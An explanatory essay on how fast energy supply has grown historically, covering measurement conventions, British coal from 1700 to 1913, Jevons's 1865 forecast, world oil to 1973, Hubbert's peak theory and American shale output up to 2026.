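# How fast energy supply has grown, and how fast it could grow

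## How energy growth is measured, and the long record

Energy supply is the flow of energy that people take from their surroundings, as food, firewood, coal, oil, gas, uranium, running water, wind and sunlight. Through most of history it grew too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Between 1800 and 2000 it grew thirtyfold, while the population grew nearly sevenfold. Until 1979 the world's economic output and its supply of fossil fuel rose and fell together, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The link has weakened since then.

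How fast energy supply can grow has become a practical question because developers of artificial intelligence want power for data centres within a few years. Some researchers have also asked how fast it could grow if machines dug the mines, made the equipment and built the plants. The historical record is the natural starting point, but its growth rates depend a good deal on what one counts.

### Units and growth rates

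The widest measure is energy capture, which is all the energy a society takes from its surroundings as food, fuel, animal and water power, or electricity. Statisticians mostly use a narrower measure, total energy supply (the older name is primary energy), which counts energy as people first obtain it, before losses in turning it into electricity or motion. The Energy Institute uses a still narrower measure that covers only commercially traded fuels and electricity from modern renewables, so it excludes gathered firewood, food and animal feed.

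World totals come in exajoules (EJ). One exajoule is 10^18 joules, or about 278 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the world used just over 600 of them in 2025. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year turns that into continuous power:

600 × 10^18 joules ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 19 × 10^12 watts

That is 19 terawatts, or about 2,300 watts for each person alive, roughly an electric heater running day and night.

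A power plant has a capacity, the most power it can deliver at one moment, in watts. Its yearly output is a different thing. A one-gigawatt plant that never stopped would deliver 8.76 TWh in a year. The capacity factor is the plant's actual output divided by that maximum: at 90%, which a well-run nuclear plant can reach, a gigawatt gives 7.9 TWh, and at 15%, a plausible figure for solar panels, it gives 1.3. The gap matters whenever someone reports growth in gigawatts. China installed 315 GW of solar panels in 2025, and its solar output rose by 336.5 TWh, about 12% of what 315 GW would yield running flat out all year. (The comparison is rough, since the panels went up throughout the year.)

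For growth over time the useful figure is the doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 1.7% a year, the world's growth rate in 2025, the doubling time T is about 41 years. At 7% it is about 10 years, and at 30% about 2.6 years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a good estimate of T for small rates but a less accurate one for large rates. At 30%, it gives 2.3 years.

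How much a quantity grows depends on both the growth rate and how long it lasts. Growth of 30% a year for two years raises a quantity by 69%, slightly less than the 72% from growth of 7% a year for eight years. An account of any expansion therefore needs its starting size, growth rate, duration, and what ended or limited it.

Studies of particular expansions use a few more terms. Build time is the time from the decision to build a plant until it delivers energy, including permits, equipment orders, construction and grid connection. The interconnection queue is the waiting list of projects that a grid operator must study before they may connect. A learning curve is the fall in a technology's unit cost each time its cumulative production doubles. Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Its energy return on energy invested (EROI)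 is the energy it delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it. Two other terms come from economic theory. Full automation is the assumption that machines can do every physical and mental task in production without human workers. The maximum reinvestment growth rate, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if all its output went into making more equipment.

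### Energy per person since the last Ice Age

A person needs roughly 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to stay alive, and any energy beyond that can go into whatever else people value. The historian Ian Morris starts from this point in *Prosperity in the very long run*. His estimates of energy capture per person, from *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), cover the most developed regions of East and West over some 16,000 years. A chart in his slides for the Hoover Institution (2023) plots the peak values from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE.

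For the leading Western region, Morris estimates that foragers used about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day around 14,000 BCE, and that people in the Roman core two thousand years ago used about 31,000. The figure then fell, and had recovered only to about 32,000 by 1700. It reached 38,000 in 1800, 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000. Between the foragers and Rome, energy use per person doubled about once every five thousand years. From 1800 to 2000 it doubled about every 77 years, a growth rate of 0.9% a year.

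Morris built the series backwards from recent national statistics. For earlier periods he used reference points such as Earl Cook's 1971 estimates in *Scientific American* for societies from hunters to modern Americans, and he filled the gaps between them using archaeological and historical evidence about how people ate, built and manufactured. The results go into an index of social development in which energy is one of four equally weighted traits. According to a blog summary by kellychang2713 (2025), the United States in 2000, at about 230,000 kilocalories, gets the full 250 points, and Japan, at about 104,000, gets a proportional 113.

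Nobody measured how much firewood the Romans burned, so the early values are informed guesses. *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, from the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, a French online reference work linked to the University of Grenoble Alpes, provides a partial check for later dates. It gives world energy use in tonnes of oil equivalent (toe; one toe is 42 gigajoules, or ten million kilocalories) and excludes food. For North America in 1900 it gives 2.9 toe per person, or about 79,000 kilocalories a day. Morris's figure for the same date, which includes food, is reasonably close at 92,000. For 1800 it gives a world average of 0.34 toe per person, or about 9,300 kilocalories a day, a quarter of Morris's figure for the Western core. Some of that gap is real, because the core was richer than the world as a whole, and some comes from Morris's wider definition, but I don't know how much each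 contributes.

 The order of magnitude and the date of the upturn are safe to use; the individual early values are not.

### The world total since 1800

According to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, 889 million people used a little over 300 million tonnes of oil equivalent (toe), about 13 EJ, in 1800. By 2000, more than six billion people used 9.2 billion toe, about 388 EJ. Energy use therefore grew by an average of 1.7% a year. Population growth accounts for 1.0 percentage point of that, and the roughly 4.5-fold rise in use per person accounts for the remaining 0.7 or so.

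Growth has varied widely around the average. The rates below are calculated from the ten-year totals in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, except in the last row, which comes from the Energy Institute, whose series leaves out most firewood.

| Period | World energy use, start to end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 305 to 483 million toe | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1850–1900 | 483 to 1,092 million toe | 1.6% | 42 years |
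| 1900–1950 | 1,092 to 2,158 million toe | 1.4% | 51 years |
| 1950–1970 | 2,158 to 5,189 million toe | 4.5% | 16 years |
| 1970–2000 | 5,189 to 9,242 million toe | 1.9% | 36 years |
| 2015–2025 | 524 to 600 EJ | 1.4% | 51 years |

Energy supply grew fastest between the Second World War and the oil shock of October 1973. Oil and gas supplied almost four-fifths of the increase between 1950 and 1970. North America, Asia, Eastern Europe and Western Europe each contributed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the increase. World population grew by about 2% a year at the time, from roughly 2.5 to 3.7 billion, and energy use per person grew by about 2.5% a year. Even with cheap oil and most of the industrial world building at once, total energy supply took 16 years to double.

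Growth is now much slower, and most of it comes from population growth. Total energy supply reached 600.31 EJ in 2025, up 1.7% on 2024 after the Energy Institute's adjustment for the extra day in 2024 (1.4% without it). Supply per person was 72.93 gigajoules, up 0.8%. Over the decade from 2015, the total grew by 1.4% a year and supply per person by only 0.4%. The total shrank by 0.2% a year in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and grew by 2.4% a year in the rest of the world.

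The nineteenth-century figures are somewhat unreliable. In 1800 wood, dung, straw and other biomass made up 298 of the 305 million toe, and for regions without records the compilers multiplied population by an assumed consumption per person. Growth before 1850 therefore partly reflects their assumptions about population. Many authors leave biomass out because nobody kept accounts of it, but this distorts the growth rate more. The series would then start from 7 million toe of coal and grow by 3.6% a year to 2000, twice the true rate, because each switch from wood to coal would count as new energy.

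### How to count solar, wind and nuclear power

Coal has an obvious energy content, the heat it gives off when it burns. A solar panel burns no fuel, so statisticians must choose a rule for adding its electricity to an energy total that consists mostly of fuel, and they have argued for decades about which rule to use.

Statisticians can count electricity from nuclear, wind and water either as the electricity itself, at 860 kilocalories per kilowatt-hour, or as the fuel a thermal power station would have burned to make it, at about 2,600. The United Nations preferred the first method, as the Encyclopédie de l'énergie recounts, while France chose the second, which made its nuclear output look larger. The International Energy Agency recommended a compromise that counts electricity from wind and water by the first method and nuclear electricity as the heat the reactors produce.

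The Energy Institute's review long used the substitution method, which divides non-fossil electricity by the efficiency of a typical thermal plant, about 40%. It now uses the physical energy content method, which resembles the compromise. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) shows how 100 TWh of electricity from each source is converted to primary energy. The table below gives the results, with the oldest rule added in the first column for comparison.

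| Source of 100 TWh of electricity | Electricity at face value | Substitution | Physical energy content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 100 TWh | 250 TWh | 100 TWh |
| Nuclear | 100 TWh | 250 TWh | about 300 TWh |
| Coal | 300 TWh | 300 TWh | 300 TWh |

Substitution changes the shares substantially. Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 10 EJ at face value and about 25 EJ by substitution. Applying substitution to all wind, solar, hydro and nuclear output would raise the 2025 world total to nearly 650 EJ and lower the fossil share from 86% to about 80%.

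Critics of the present rule say that it overstates the contribution of fossil fuels. Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* that roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as waste heat, which a cleaner system would not have to replace. The objection to substitution is that it adds energy nobody produced, and Our World in Data (2026) acknowledges that the method overstates the true amount of energy. The Energy Institute also dropped substitution because the same work will need less primary energy as electricity replaces fuel, and it thought the statistics should reflect this.

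Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions. Substitution estimates how much fuel a source saves, while physical energy content measures how much energy enters the system. The choice hardly matters for the long-run growth of the total. The World Energy Council's total for 2000 is 16% higher than the one above, largely because it uses a different rule for electricity, but it would raise the two-century growth rate only from 1.7% to 1.8%. The choice matters much more for the coming decades. Under the physical energy content method, a country that replaced all its coal plants with solar panels would report a fall in total energy supply even if it generated just as much electricity, so an expansion of electricity is better measured in terawatt-hours of electricity.

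### Why small sources grow faster than the total

Solar output grew by 30% in 2025, a rate the world total has never come near. A source adds to the growth of the total in proportion to its share, and solar began the year at about 1.3% of world supply. Thirty per cent of 1.3% is 0.4%. In energy terms solar added about 2.3 EJ, while oil, gas and coal, growing by around 1% between them, added about 4.6. (By substitution solar would have added nearly 6 EJ and come out ahead, so the counting rule decides even this.)

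The same arithmetic applied to coal when coal was new. World coal use grew by about 4% a year from 1800 to the First World War, while total energy use grew by about 1.4%, because for most of that time the total was largely wood. The arithmetic also applies to countries. Vietnam's energy supply grew by 6.6% a year between 2015 and 2025 and nearly doubled, but at 4.7 EJ it is still less than 1% of the world's.

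A small industry can also grow faster than the whole energy system because it can draw its steel, workers, factories and finance from an economy many times its size, and can take customers from older sources without total demand rising. The energy system as a whole has much less to draw on relative to its size. Growth of 30% in the world total would have meant adding 180 EJ in a year, more than all the coal the world burned in 2025. If solar kept growing by 30% a year, it would match today's world supply in about 16 years. Well before then, either its growth would have to slow or the total would have to grow faster than it did between 1950 and 1970.

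## British coal, 1700 to 1913

Britain was the first country to run almost entirely on a fossil fuel, and the change took about three centuries. In the 1560s coal supplied roughly a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales, counting people's food and the fodder of working animals. It supplied half by 1700, 79% around 1800 and 92% in the 1850s, when it had almost no older fuel left to replace and so grew at almost the same rate as the total energy supply. *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2010) brings these estimates together with figures for coal output.

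| Period | British coal output, million tons | Growth per year | Doubling time | Coal's share of energy, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s–1700 | 0.23 to 2.6 | 1.8% | 38 years | 11% to 50% |
| 1700–1800 | 2.6 to 15.0 | 1.8% | 40 years | 50% to 79% |
| 1800–1850s | 15.0 to 74.1 | 2.9% | 24 years | 79% to 92% |
| 1854–1913 | 64.7 to 287.4 | 2.6% | 27 years | 92% at the start |

The output figures in the last row are the yearly returns in *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The others are Wrigley's. A ton is the British long ton of 1,016 kilograms. The returns for 1854 to 1859 average 66 million tons, a tenth below Wrigley's average for the decade. In *The Coal Question*, first published in 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noted that the returns left out coal burnt or wasted at the pits, which he guessed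 at five million tons a year or more. This omission probably explains much of the gap.

Coal output grew by 3.7% a year from 1854 to 1873, nearly doubling, and then by 2.0% a year for the next four decades. The figures for total energy in England and Wales rise from 517 petajoules (thousandths of an exajoule) around 1800 to 1,835 in the 1850s. That is growth of 2.3% a year, about half the world's rate between 1950 and 1970.

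### World coal

World coal use rose from about 7 million toe in 1800 to 2,116 million in 2000, an average of 2.9% a year. The ten-year totals in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie imply that it grew 3.8% a year from 1800 to 1850, 4.8% from 1850 to 1900, and only 1.2% from 1910 to 2000.

The starting figure is almost certainly too low, because England and Wales alone used 409 petajoules of coal around 1800, or nearly 10 million toe, according to Wrigley's table. If the world total was 10 million toe, growth averaged about 3% a year from 1800 to 1850 and 2.7% a year over the two centuries.

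Coal use grew fastest in countries that adopted it late. In North America it rose from 4.7 million toe in 1850 to 149 million in 1900, which is 7.2% a year, or a doubling every ten years. American firms could start with engines, rails and mining methods that the British had spent 150 years developing. There was also much firewood to replace, since coal supplied only 6% of North American energy in 1850. Total energy use there grew by just 2.2% a year over the same period, close to the British rate.

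### Steam engines, mines and railways

Water was the first limit on British mining, because it seeps into every mine and the problem gets worse with depth. Miners drained shallow workings through sloping tunnels or with pumps driven by horses, windmills or waterwheels. The mining historian Michael Flinn, whom Wrigley quotes, judged that these methods almost always failed somewhere between 90 and 150 feet down, and most British coal lay deeper. Inventors knew that a better pump would be valuable. In the thirty years after 1660, more than two-fifths of all patents were for steam engines to drain mines or for ways of smelting metal with coal.

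Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam pump in 1712. His engine filled a cylinder with steam beneath a piston, then cooled it with a jet of water. The steam condensed, the air outside pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam pulled up the pump rod. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted nearly all the fuel. This hardly mattered at a coal mine, where the fuel needed no transport, but far from a coalfield the cost of bringing in coal made the engine too expensive to run. The first engines therefore worked mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water so that miners could reach more coal.

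James Watt patented an engine with a separate condenser in 1769, and the first ones began working in 1776. The main cylinder stayed hot, so the engine burned much less coal than earlier engines and could be profitable away from the coalfields. But cheap coal weakened the incentive to switch. Jevons observed that where coal is cheap, a simple, wasteful engine is more profitable than a costly, efficient one, and that Britain's finest engines were in Cornwall, which had copper and tin mines but no coal.

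Coal also had to reach buyers, and without a canal or railway its price doubled within ten miles of the pit. But a mine produces tens of thousands of tons a year in one place, whereas firewood comes from a wide area along many small roads. An expensive route to a single town can therefore pay for itself if it carries coal. This reasoning led to the canal that joined the Worsley mines to Manchester in 1761, and to the tracks on which horses pulled coal waggons down to the rivers. George Stephenson, who had worked for the Durham mines, used their track gauge almost unchanged for the Stockton and Darlington Railway, which opened with steam locomotives in 1825.

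Railways also increased demand for coal because they needed iron. A French official quoted by Jevons estimated that making a ton of cast iron took about two and a half tons of coal, and that making a ton of wrought iron from ore took at least five. Growth in coal, iron and railways therefore reinforced itself. Engines let miners dig deeper and produce more coal, which was used to make iron for engines and rails. Railways carried coal to new customers, whose orders paid for more pits with more water to pump out.

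About fifty years passed between the first rush of patents and Newcomen's engine of 1712, 64 between Newcomen's engine and Watt's, and 49 between Watt's engine and the Stockton and Darlington Railway of 1825. British coal output doubled only about three times between 1712 and 1825.

The steam engine did not raise the growth rate at first either. Output grew by 1.8% a year in the century after 1700, the same rate as before. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* makes a similar point about England, where coal use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, and attributes the growth to the demand for heat. Brewers, brickmakers, glassmakers and salt boilers had largely switched to coal by 1700, before Newcomen built his first engine. In the eighteenth century, the engine kept growth from stopping by draining mines. Flinn judged that British mining could scarcely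 have expanded with the drainage methods of 1700. Growth did speed up within the century, from 1.4% a year in the first half to 2.1% in the second.

### Why growth stayed at a few percent

A feedback loop grows only as fast as its slowest part, which in coal mining was cutting the coal. Steam engines pumped water and wound coal up the shaft, but men still cut it by hand. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* calls it an irony that mining stayed labour-intensive while coal transformed other industries. According to census figures in Jevons, the number of coal miners in Britain grew from 183,389 in 1851 to 246,613 in 1861, an increase of 3.0% a year. The number of collieries grew by 3.1% a year, and the number of pits in Northumberland and Durham rose at about the same rate, from 41 in 1799 to 289 in 1864. Output grew slightly faster, at 3.7% a year between 1854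 and 1861. The industry expanded mostly by adding mines and miners much like the existing ones, with each miner raising about 350 tons a year.

At that level of output per miner, growth of 10% a year would have required the number of miners to double about every seven years. England's population grew by about 1.3% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, judging by Wrigley's figure for 1800 and the one for 1851 in *The Path to Sustained Growth*. The mining workforce was therefore already growing more than twice as fast as the population. Some contemporaries feared that the supply of miners would run out because they had to be "born and bred" to the work. Jevons replied that the census showed no shortage so far.

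Deep shafts were also slow to sink. The Monkwearmouth pit in County Durham took twenty years, and the Dukinfield pit near Manchester, begun in June 1849, reached its coal at 2,150 feet in March 1859. The cost of a shaft rose faster than its depth, and the owners paid interest for years before they sold any coal, and they risked finding none. But these were extreme cases. Britain had begun only one deeper pit since Monkwearmouth, and coal from shallower mines was still plentiful.

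Demand was probably the tighter limit in ordinary years. Households burned about a third of the coal in the early nineteenth century, and their needs rose with population and income. Industrial buyers first had to build the furnaces, mills and engines that would burn it. When orders came, the mines could respond quickly. Output in the official returns was flat at about 65 million tons from 1854 to 1858, then rose 29% in two years, to 84 million in 1860. Mine owners made these returns voluntarily, so better reporting may explain part of the jump. Jevons also conceded that coal prices had risen only moderately by the time he wrote. They would probably have risen more if the mines had been unable to meet demand.

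### Whether coal caused the Industrial Revolution

If demand set the pace, coal may have followed Britain's industrial growth more than it caused it, but historians disagree about this. Wrigley argues that an economy dependent on the land must eventually stop growing, because food, fodder, fuel and raw materials all compete for the same acres. Replacing English coal with firewood in 1800 would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, more than a third of the country. The economic historian Robert Allen argues instead that coal mattered because it was cheap and British wages were high, which made machines that burned coal to save labour profitable in Britain before anywhere else. Consistent with this, Britain had 75% of the combined stationary steam power of Britain, France, Prussia and Belgium in 1840.

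Joel Mokyr thinks industrialisation depended most on the growth of scientific and technical knowledge and could have gone ahead without coal, though more slowly. Gregory Clark and David Jacks studied coal prices and the rents that mine owners paid to landowners. They concluded that output rose mainly because demand rose, that the mines could have expanded earlier if demand had been higher, and that having coal reserves added very little to British incomes.

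The disagreement is about what Britain would have done without coal. Wrigley's acreage assumes that English woodland would have replaced all of it, whereas a country without coal would have imported timber and iron, used more water power and burned less fuel. That objection is fair for 1800, and it gives the sceptics a good case about how industrial growth began. Their case about how it continued is much weaker, because at the same ratio of about an acre per ton, replacing English coal output in the 1850s would have required over 50 million acres of woodland, and England's total area is 32 million acres.

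### A forecast from 1865

Jevons wanted to know how long the growth could continue. He rejected all the older estimates of coal output, since even the highest, made in 1854, fell eight million tons short of what the first official returns showed. That left him ten years of data. Output had grown by 3.26% a year between 1854 and 1863. Because coal use rose and fell with trade, he also compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and got 3.7%. He settled on 3.5%, at which output doubles every 20 years, and projected it forward from 83.6 million tons in 1861. A century of such growth multiplies the starting figure by 31:

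83.6 million × 1.035^100 ≈ 2,607 million tons in 1961

If coal use had kept growing by 3.5% a year from its 1861 rate, Britain would have dug up about 103 billion tons by 1970. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. That stock would have lasted almost a thousand years at the 1861 rate, but only 104 years with 3.5% annual growth. Jevons saw that the size of the stock made little difference under such growth, since 50% more coal would have lasted only about 12 years longer.

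He did not expect any of this, and concluded instead that "we cannot long maintain our present rate of increase of consumption". He argued that miners would have to dig deeper, which would make coal more expensive and slow growth long before the coal ran out. He thought it reasonable to suppose that this would happen within half a century, with coal use by then at three or four times its level in the early 1860s.

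| Year | Jevons's projection at 3.5%, million tons | Actual output, million tons | Actual as share of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 86.0 | 103% |
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | 100% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 | 93% |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 | 79% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 | 66% |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 | 58% |

The projection was almost exact for ten years and then was increasingly too high, partly because it was based on a short run of data. Jevons thought coal use had risen eightfold in sixty years, which would fit growth of 3.5% a year, but he relied on a guess of ten million tons for the start of the century. Using Wrigley's figure of 15 million tons instead gives growth of 2.9% a year up to 1861.

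His guess about the check was far more accurate. Output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, which was 3.3 times the output of 1863 but only a ninth of the tonnage projected for 1961. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) credits him with foreseeing what would happen to British coal, but the timing does not prove that he was right about the cause. Slower growth after 1873 fits his account of mines becoming deeper and more expensive to work, but it also fits slower growth in demand, and output figures alone cannot separate the two. The fall after 1913 began with the war, which brought output down to 228 million tons by 1918.

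Coal remained Britain's main source of energy until the 1950s, when oil and natural gas began to replace it. British mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), less than four hours' output at the 1913 rate. Britain became a net importer of coal, although Jevons had ruled out large imports as a commercial absurdity. He also dismissed the idea that petroleum could replace coal. The petroleum he discussed was oil made from a few special coal seams, some of which had at most twenty years left.

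## Oil, 1859 to 1973, and American shale

The American oil industry began with Edwin Drake's well at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in 1859, six years before Jevons dismissed petroleum. According to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, North Americans used about 69,000 toe of oil in 1860, roughly half a million barrels, and 2.4 million toe in 1880. Consumption grew nearly 20% a year, doubling every four years, but from almost nothing. Even in 1880, oil supplied less than 1% of the world's energy.

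### World output to 1973

Growth then settled near 7% a year for most of a century. The output figures below come from *Oil production*, a data file from a 1989 statistics textbook by David Moore and George McCabe. The file draws mainly on official American statistics. The last column is based on the energy in a barrel (159 litres), about 5.7 gigajoules.

| Period | World crude output, million barrels a year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Average yearly addition |
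|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | 30 to 149 | 8.3% | 9 years | 0.03 EJ |
| 1900–1920 | 149 to 689 | 8.0% | 9 years | 0.15 EJ |
| 1920–1930 | 689 to 1,412 | 7.4% | 10 years | 0.4 EJ |
| 1930–1950 | 1,412 to 3,803 | 5.1% | 14 years | 0.7 EJ |
| 1950–1960 | 3,803 to 7,674 | 7.3% | 10 years | 2.2 EJ |
| 1960–1972 | 7,674 to 18,584 | 7.6% | 9 years | 5.2 EJ |

From 1880 to 1972 world oil output grew by 7.2% a year, from 0.17 EJ to 106 EJ. It doubled about nine times, and the only long slowdown came during the Depression and the Second World War. The Shell geologist M. King Hubbert also put the world's growth at 7% a year in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). World oil use took 80 years to rise from 10 million toe in 1890 to 2,237 million toe in 1970, while coal took nearly two centuries to cover the same range.

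From 1962 to 1972, the last decade of this growth, annual oil output rose by an average of 970 million barrels each year. That is 5.5 EJ a year, or about 3% of the world's energy supply at the time. Solar power added 2.3 EJ in 2025 measured as electricity, or nearly 6 EJ by the substitution method, so it has only now matched the pace of oil in the 1960s, and only by the second measure. Oil supplied 31% of the world's energy in 1960 and 43% in 1970, and accounted for about 65% of the growth in supply between those years.

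### Why oil grew faster than coal

British coal output could grow only slightly faster than the number of men cutting it. An oil well needs a crew during drilling, but afterwards underground pressure or a pump brings up the oil, and one worker can look after many wells. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*, counted 511,000 producing wells in the United States in 1954 and 531,000 in 1970. The number of wells rose by 4% while output rose by 52%. Part of that gain came from wells whose output Texas and other states had earlier restricted to support the price. Most American wells were small. The average well produced 18 barrels a day in 1970, which over a year is about as much energy as four of Jevons's miners dug in the same time.

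Oil is also easier to move than coal. Pumps push it through pipelines and into tankers, whereas coal has to be loaded and unloaded at every change of transport. A tonne of oil holds about 50% more energy than a tonne of coal. Cheap transport meant that the best fields could supply the whole world, however remote they were. This mattered more as companies explored the Middle East. Hubbert raised the estimate of the region's recoverable oil from 155 billion barrels, a figure only a few years old, to 375 billion.

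Early demand for oil came from kerosene lamps, then surged in the late 1800s as the internal combustion engine spread, according to Visualizing Energy's *The history of global oil production*. Petrol, diesel and jet fuel now make up three-quarters of American refinery output, the U.S. Department of Energy reports. Oil also replaced some coal. In the 1950s, North American coal use fell from 315 to 228 million tonnes of oil equivalent, while oil use rose from 342 to 513 million.

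The time from discovery to full output varied widely between fields. In 1930 drillers found the East Texas field, which held about six billion barrels, and within a year it was producing several hundred thousand barrels a day. In Illinois, companies began a new round of exploration in 1937 with the seismograph, which maps buried rock using sound waves, and the state's output peaked three years later. Remote fields took longer. Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, discovered in 1968, had no pipeline until 1977, when the state's output jumped from 173,000 to 464,000 barrels a day. The largest field, Ghawar in Saudi Arabia, began producing in 1951, three years after its discovery, but did not peak until around 1980. A giant field could therefore start quickly if it lay near a pipeline or port, but its later expansion depended largely on how much oil its owners could sell.

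### The break of 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Two weeks later Saudi Arabia and other Arab countries cut their overall oil production and banned oil exports to the United States, which was supporting Israel. Oil prices quadrupled (David Deming, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, 2023).

World oil output was 20.4 billion barrels in 1974 and 19.6 billion in 1984. Oil use grew by 8.1% a year in the 1960s, 3.0% in the 1970s and 0.4% in the 1980s. Expensive oil gave buyers a reason to use less or switch fuels, and in North America coal and nuclear power took over part of its market. Growth in oil use has never returned to its 1960s rate. The world used 103 million barrels a day in 2025, 1.3% more than in 2024, according to the Energy Institute.

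Physical exhaustion cannot explain the break, because world output was two-thirds higher in 2018 than in 1974, at 34 billion barrels by Deming's figures. But depletion in the United States did help to cause the crisis. American output peaked in 1970, and imports had roughly doubled to 6.2 million barrels a day by 1973, which left the country much more exposed to an embargo. The market was also tightening before the war. The price had already doubled by 1973, and growth in world output had slowed to 5.5% a year between 1970 and 1972.

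### Hubbert's forecast

The American peak made Hubbert famous, because he had predicted it in 1956. His method starts from the fact that output of any finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P(t) is output in year t, the area under the curve is the total amount that people ever extract:

∫ P(t) dt = Q

Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total (Q), of which producers had already extracted 52.5 billion. The remaining 97.5 billion had to cover both the rest of the rise in production and a long decline. He could hardly draw a curve that fit these figures unless it peaked around 1965. As Jevons had found with coal, a much larger supply made little difference to the timing. Adding another 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight East Texas fields, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

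The second date was right, but the predicted peak was somewhat low. Hubbert's higher curve peaked at 8.2 million barrels a day, while actual output reached 10 million in November 1970, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Output then declined, though not in every year, from 3.5 billion barrels in 1970 to 1.8 billion in 2008. After 2008 the forecast failed. Output passed the old peak in 2018, and by the end of 2021 the country had extracted 239 billion barrels in total, well above Hubbert's higher figure.

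Deming concludes that the theory was wrong from the start. Hubbert had conceded that a production curve can have several peaks, and one of his own examples, Illinois, had two because the seismograph opened up new fields. Demand also shapes the curve. Output of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell almost exactly as Hubbert's theory would predict, but it fell because people stopped buying it, while plenty remained in the ground. These are good objections. Deming also claims that Hubbert's politics biased his work, but this doesn't affect the calculation. The forecast did work for four decades as an estimate of the oil that producers could reach with the methods of 1956, allowing for some improvement, but it gave no way to predict when better methods would arrive.

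In his world forecast, Hubbert assumed that the world would eventually extract 1,250 billion barrels and that output would peak around 2000 at about 14 billion barrels a year, roughly two and a half times the 1956 rate. World output reached that level in 1968 and kept rising. So even a theory based on exhaustion, which used a resource estimate that proved very low, gave no reason to expect world output to stall in 1973.

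Hubbert was right that 7% growth could not last. Deming cites an estimate that the world's ultimate oil resource is about 10 trillion barrels, eight times Hubbert's figure. If output had kept growing at 7.2% a year after 1972, the world would have used all of that oil by about 2024.

### American shale, 2008 to 2019

The rise that ended Hubbert's run of success came from shale, a dense rock whose pores are too poorly connected for oil to flow to an ordinary well. Companies learned to drill down to the layer, turn the drill sideways to follow it, and pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. The last step is called hydraulic fracturing, or fracking.

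American crude output grew from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 12.3 million in 2019. That is about 8.5% a year, slightly faster than world oil output grew before 1973. Older fields supplied most of the 2008 output, so shale output itself grew even faster. The largest yearly rise, in 2018, was about 1.6 million barrels a day, or 3.3 EJ. This was 60% of the average yearly rise in world oil output in the decade before 1973. American producers could draw on existing drilling firms, pipelines and refineries, and on investors willing to lend.

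A new shale well takes three to nine months to start producing, according to BOE Report's *Record-low U.S. shale well backlog curbs fast output gains amid export surge* (2026), and costs $8 million to $10 million to drill and frack. A company that has already drilled a well but not finished it can start producing oil in six to nine weeks for $5 million to $6 million. By comparison, the Dukinfield coal shaft took ten years. Short build times let companies expand in small steps and learn from each one. But a shale well's output drops steeply in its first years, so as the industry grew, it had to drill more and more wells just to keep output level.

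Growth stopped whenever prices fell far enough. The Department of Energy reports that combined output of crude and natural gas liquids rose 88% between 2008 and 2015, then dipped in 2016 after oil prices collapsed. Crude output fell by 8% in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand, and did not pass its 2019 level until 2023. It grew by an average of only 1.5% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. Bousso (2026), in *Iran war boosts US shale oil but only so much*, says growth has slowed mainly because investors pressed companies after the price collapse to return money instead of chasing volume, and because the companies are now running short of their best drilling sites.

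A price shock in 2026 provides some evidence on which mattered more. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and the Strait of Hormuz, the route for most Middle Eastern oil exports, closed to almost all shipping. JPMorgan estimated that the disruption would reach 13 million barrels a day in April. The American oil price averaged $84 a barrel through August, up from $65 in 2025, while the average new well in the two largest parts of the Permian Basin, the main shale region, broke even at $63 to $69. Yet output in the first half of the year rose only 0.3 million barrels a day from a year earlier, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). About two-thirds of that increase came from offshore projects in the Gulf of Mexico that companies had committed to years before.

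Part of the delay was build time. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil Supply*, estimate that American output effectively does not respond to price within a month or a quarter. The stock of unfinished wells was also at a record low, because companies had used up many of them in 2025 to save money.

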